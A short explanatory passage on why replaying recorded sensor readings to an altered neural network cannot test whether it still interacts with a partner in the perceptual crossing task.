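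Replay is also limited because the recorded readings no longer respond to what the network does. In the perceptual crossing task, the other agent's responses are what distinguish it from its shadow. An analyst can use replay to see how an altered network reacts to a recorded encounter, but has to put the network back in its body to find out whether it can keep interacting with a partner.
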